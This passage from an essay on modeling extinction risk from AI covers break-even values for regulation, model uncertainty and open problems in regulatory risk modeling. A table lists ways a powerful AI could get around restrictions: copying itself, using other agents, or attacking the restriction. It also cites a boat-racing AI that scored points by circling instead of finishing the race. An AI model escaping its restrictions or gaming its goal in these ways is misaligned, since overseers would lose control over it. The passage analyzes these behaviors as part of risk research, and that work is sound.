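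This reply is correct, but it doesn't require anyone to know the risk precisely. In the example, the government only has to decide whether the risk is above or below 0.2%, and both of the tournament's medians, 0.38% and 3%, are above it. If the rule cost 5 units, the break-even value would be 1%, which lies between the medians, and the government would have to decide which median to trust. So the dispute over probabilities matters most for expensive policies. Both sides can often support the same low-cost rule, which is the kind of policy Narayanan and Kapoor want.

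The tournament provides some evidence for this. Hadshar reports that experts and superforecasters would both give AI the largest share of an extra $10,000, or of the time of 100 new researchers, although their estimates of the risk of extinction differed by a factor of eight. They agreed less about how to spend $50 billion in a world that had spent nothing yet. In the final survey, the superforecasters put nuclear risk first. One of the skeptics quoted by Rosenberg and colleagues thought the right response to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity was the same as to a 25% chance, because both are far too high.

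A government that waits for conclusive data may leave people unprotected, but one that acts too early may lock in measures that don't work. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma." A break-even value at least shows what a government is assuming when it chooses to wait, even if the number is unreliable. Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism would still apply to an official who quotes 3% as if someone had measured it.

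### What a model must contain to test the argument

A theory that could replace personal judgment would help. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, ask what a formal model would need to contain to test the argument for extinction risk from AI, without taking a position on whether that argument is right.

They start from the premise that an inaccurate model can still be informative. Suppose Bob tells Alice that her rocket, which points straight at the Moon, will miss because the Moon will move before it arrives. Alice could test this claim with a crude model in which the Moon moves, but not with one in which it stands still, however detailed and accurate the rest of that model was.

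The claim that they examine is that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. Each step in the argument for it requires something of the model:

| Step in the argument | What the model must include | Example that falls short |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People can't specify their values perfectly | "Human" and "harm" can't be basic labels | An agent with two actions, "help" and "harm" |
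| A wrong goal gives an AI reasons to disrupt its surroundings | The AI can change or dismantle almost anything | An online meeting space full of inert objects |
| Extreme disruption would kill everyone | Some outcomes represent human extinction | A racing game in which a boat can crash |
| A powerful AI can get around restrictions | At least one way to do so, such as using other agents, copying itself, or attacking the restriction | A model in which the rules that bind the AI exist outside its world |

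The modelers must also have tried to represent reality, rather than borrowing a convenient game as a metaphor. For a rigorous proof, an outstanding team of experts would have to be able to find a strategy for the AI and prove that it is close to optimal. This is possible for simple games and some versions of poker, but not for the real world or a realistic simulation of it.

The last condition in the table requires a model to be simple, but the others make it more complicated. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that a formal test might be extremely difficult, and that current scientific methods could fail to detect the danger, if it exists. Experiments are also difficult, because the most direct ones would require building the kind of AI that might be dangerous.

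By this standard, most of the models described so far can't test the argument for catastrophe. Carlsmith's chain, *Racing to the Precipice* and the small model of five projects all attach a probability to something labeled "catastrophe" or "disaster", just as the first example in the table has an action labeled "harm". They can show what follows from a given risk, for example that more competitors increase it, but the risk has to come from outside the model.

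This limitation still allows partial tests. Kovarik and colleagues themselves say that a model too complicated for proofs can still be useful for experiments. Researchers can also study one step at a time. In a well-known case, an AI in a boat-racing game scored points by going in circles instead of finishing the race, a small example of a designer specifying the wrong goal and not foreseeing the result. Such examples support the first step, but they don't show that the steps would all hold for a far more powerful system, as the extinction argument requires.

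The argument that the risk may be invisible also doesn't favor either side. If models can't confirm that a powerful AI would probably kill everyone, they can't confirm that the chance is one in a million either, so a very low estimate needs evidence as much as a high one does.

### Allowing for a wrong model

Very low numbers have a further weakness, which Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg described in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). A calculated risk is only right if the calculation is sound, so the chance of a mistake has to be part of the estimate:

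total risk = P(sound) × risk according to the model + P(unsound) × risk if the model is unsound

Suppose a model puts the risk at 0.1%, has a 90% chance of being sound, and the risk is 5% if it isn't. The total is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%, almost six times the model's figure. About 85% of the total comes from the possibility that the model is wrong. The table keeps the 90% and the 5% and changes only the model's result:

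| Risk according to the model | Total risk |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 1.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.59% |
| 0.001% | 0.50% |
| 0% | 0.50% |

The correction barely changes the highest figure but accounts for most of the lowest ones. Improving the model so that its result fell from 0.1% to 0.001% would reduce the total by less than a sixth, so finding out whether the model is sound would be far more valuable.

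A model can be unsound because of an arithmetic mistake, an omission, or a false theory. The *AI 2027* model's code used the wrong average, and the model left out the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Omissions can be serious even in well-understood physics. In 1954, American scientists expected about 6 megatons from the Castle Bravo nuclear test and got 15, because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb wouldn't add to the yield.

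Thorstad's values for Carlsmith's premises multiply to 0.00002%, the most extreme estimate in this debate. Someone who gave his reasoning a 99% chance of being sound, and otherwise put the risk at 5%, would arrive at about 0.05%, or 2,500 times his figure. It is very hard to be confident enough in any argument about AI to justify his figure. But Thorstad may have already allowed for mistakes when he chose his values, in which case this correction would count the same doubt twice.

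The method's weak point is the 5%, the estimate that replaces the model's if the model is unsound. It may have even less support than the model's estimate. With 0.2% instead of 5%, the total in the first example would be 0.11%, barely above the model's own figure. Someone could also make any imagined disaster look worrying by assuming a high risk in case the reassuring argument is wrong. Finding an error in a safety calculation removes a reason for confidence, but it isn't evidence that the disaster will happen. The 5% therefore needs its own support, such as a second model with different assumptions or the estimates of people who reject the first one.

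### What the 2026 workshop left open

People who build risk models for regulators face the same problems, but with legal deadlines. The EU AI Act's code of practice requires developers of the most advanced AI models to use "state of the art" risk modeling without defining it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, the September 2026 report on a workshop with 22 experts, finds no consensus on what the state of the art is.

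One open problem is how to structure the models. Nuclear engineers showed in 1975 that they could break a reactor accident into smaller failures, estimate the probability of each, and combine the estimates. This works when people can list in advance the ways a machine might fail, which they can't do for general-purpose AI because people use it for so many tasks in so many settings.

The report compares two proposals. One describes scenarios that lead from a hazard to a harm, then estimates how likely and how severe each is. The other uses Bayesian networks to help set limits on acceptable risk. The first resembles Carlsmith's chain and the second resembles MTAIR's map, with similar strengths and weaknesses. The report also treats using several models together as an open question. This may be the most useful of the structural questions for anyone worried about the wrong-model problem, because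 a second model can show how much depends on the first one's assumptions.

Eliciting well-calibrated probabilities from experts remains difficult. One advantage of a Bayesian network is that modelers can update an expert's first guess as results arrive from benchmarks, incidents and *red-team exercises*, in which testers act as attackers. But they still have to decide how much weight to give each result, and people may disagree about that on questions such as METR's. Another approach in the report is to give bands of risk instead of exact probabilities and record the assumptions behind them. This avoids false precision, although a band is little help if the break-even value for a decision falls inside it.

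The report raises two questions about validation without claiming to answer them: how to measure the quality of a risk model, and how to keep track of its assumptions as AI changes. It recommends combining the models with independent evaluations, disclosing different amounts of detail to different audiences, and setting up institutions to maintain and update the models. Updates matter because a model with values from 2022 would contain the same underestimates of AI progress as the tournament's forecasts.

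The report focuses on catastrophic misuse, especially cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on some kinds of loss of control. Modelers will probably be able to validate the cyberattack models first, because attacks are common enough for them to compare predicted success rates with actual ones and correct the models within months.
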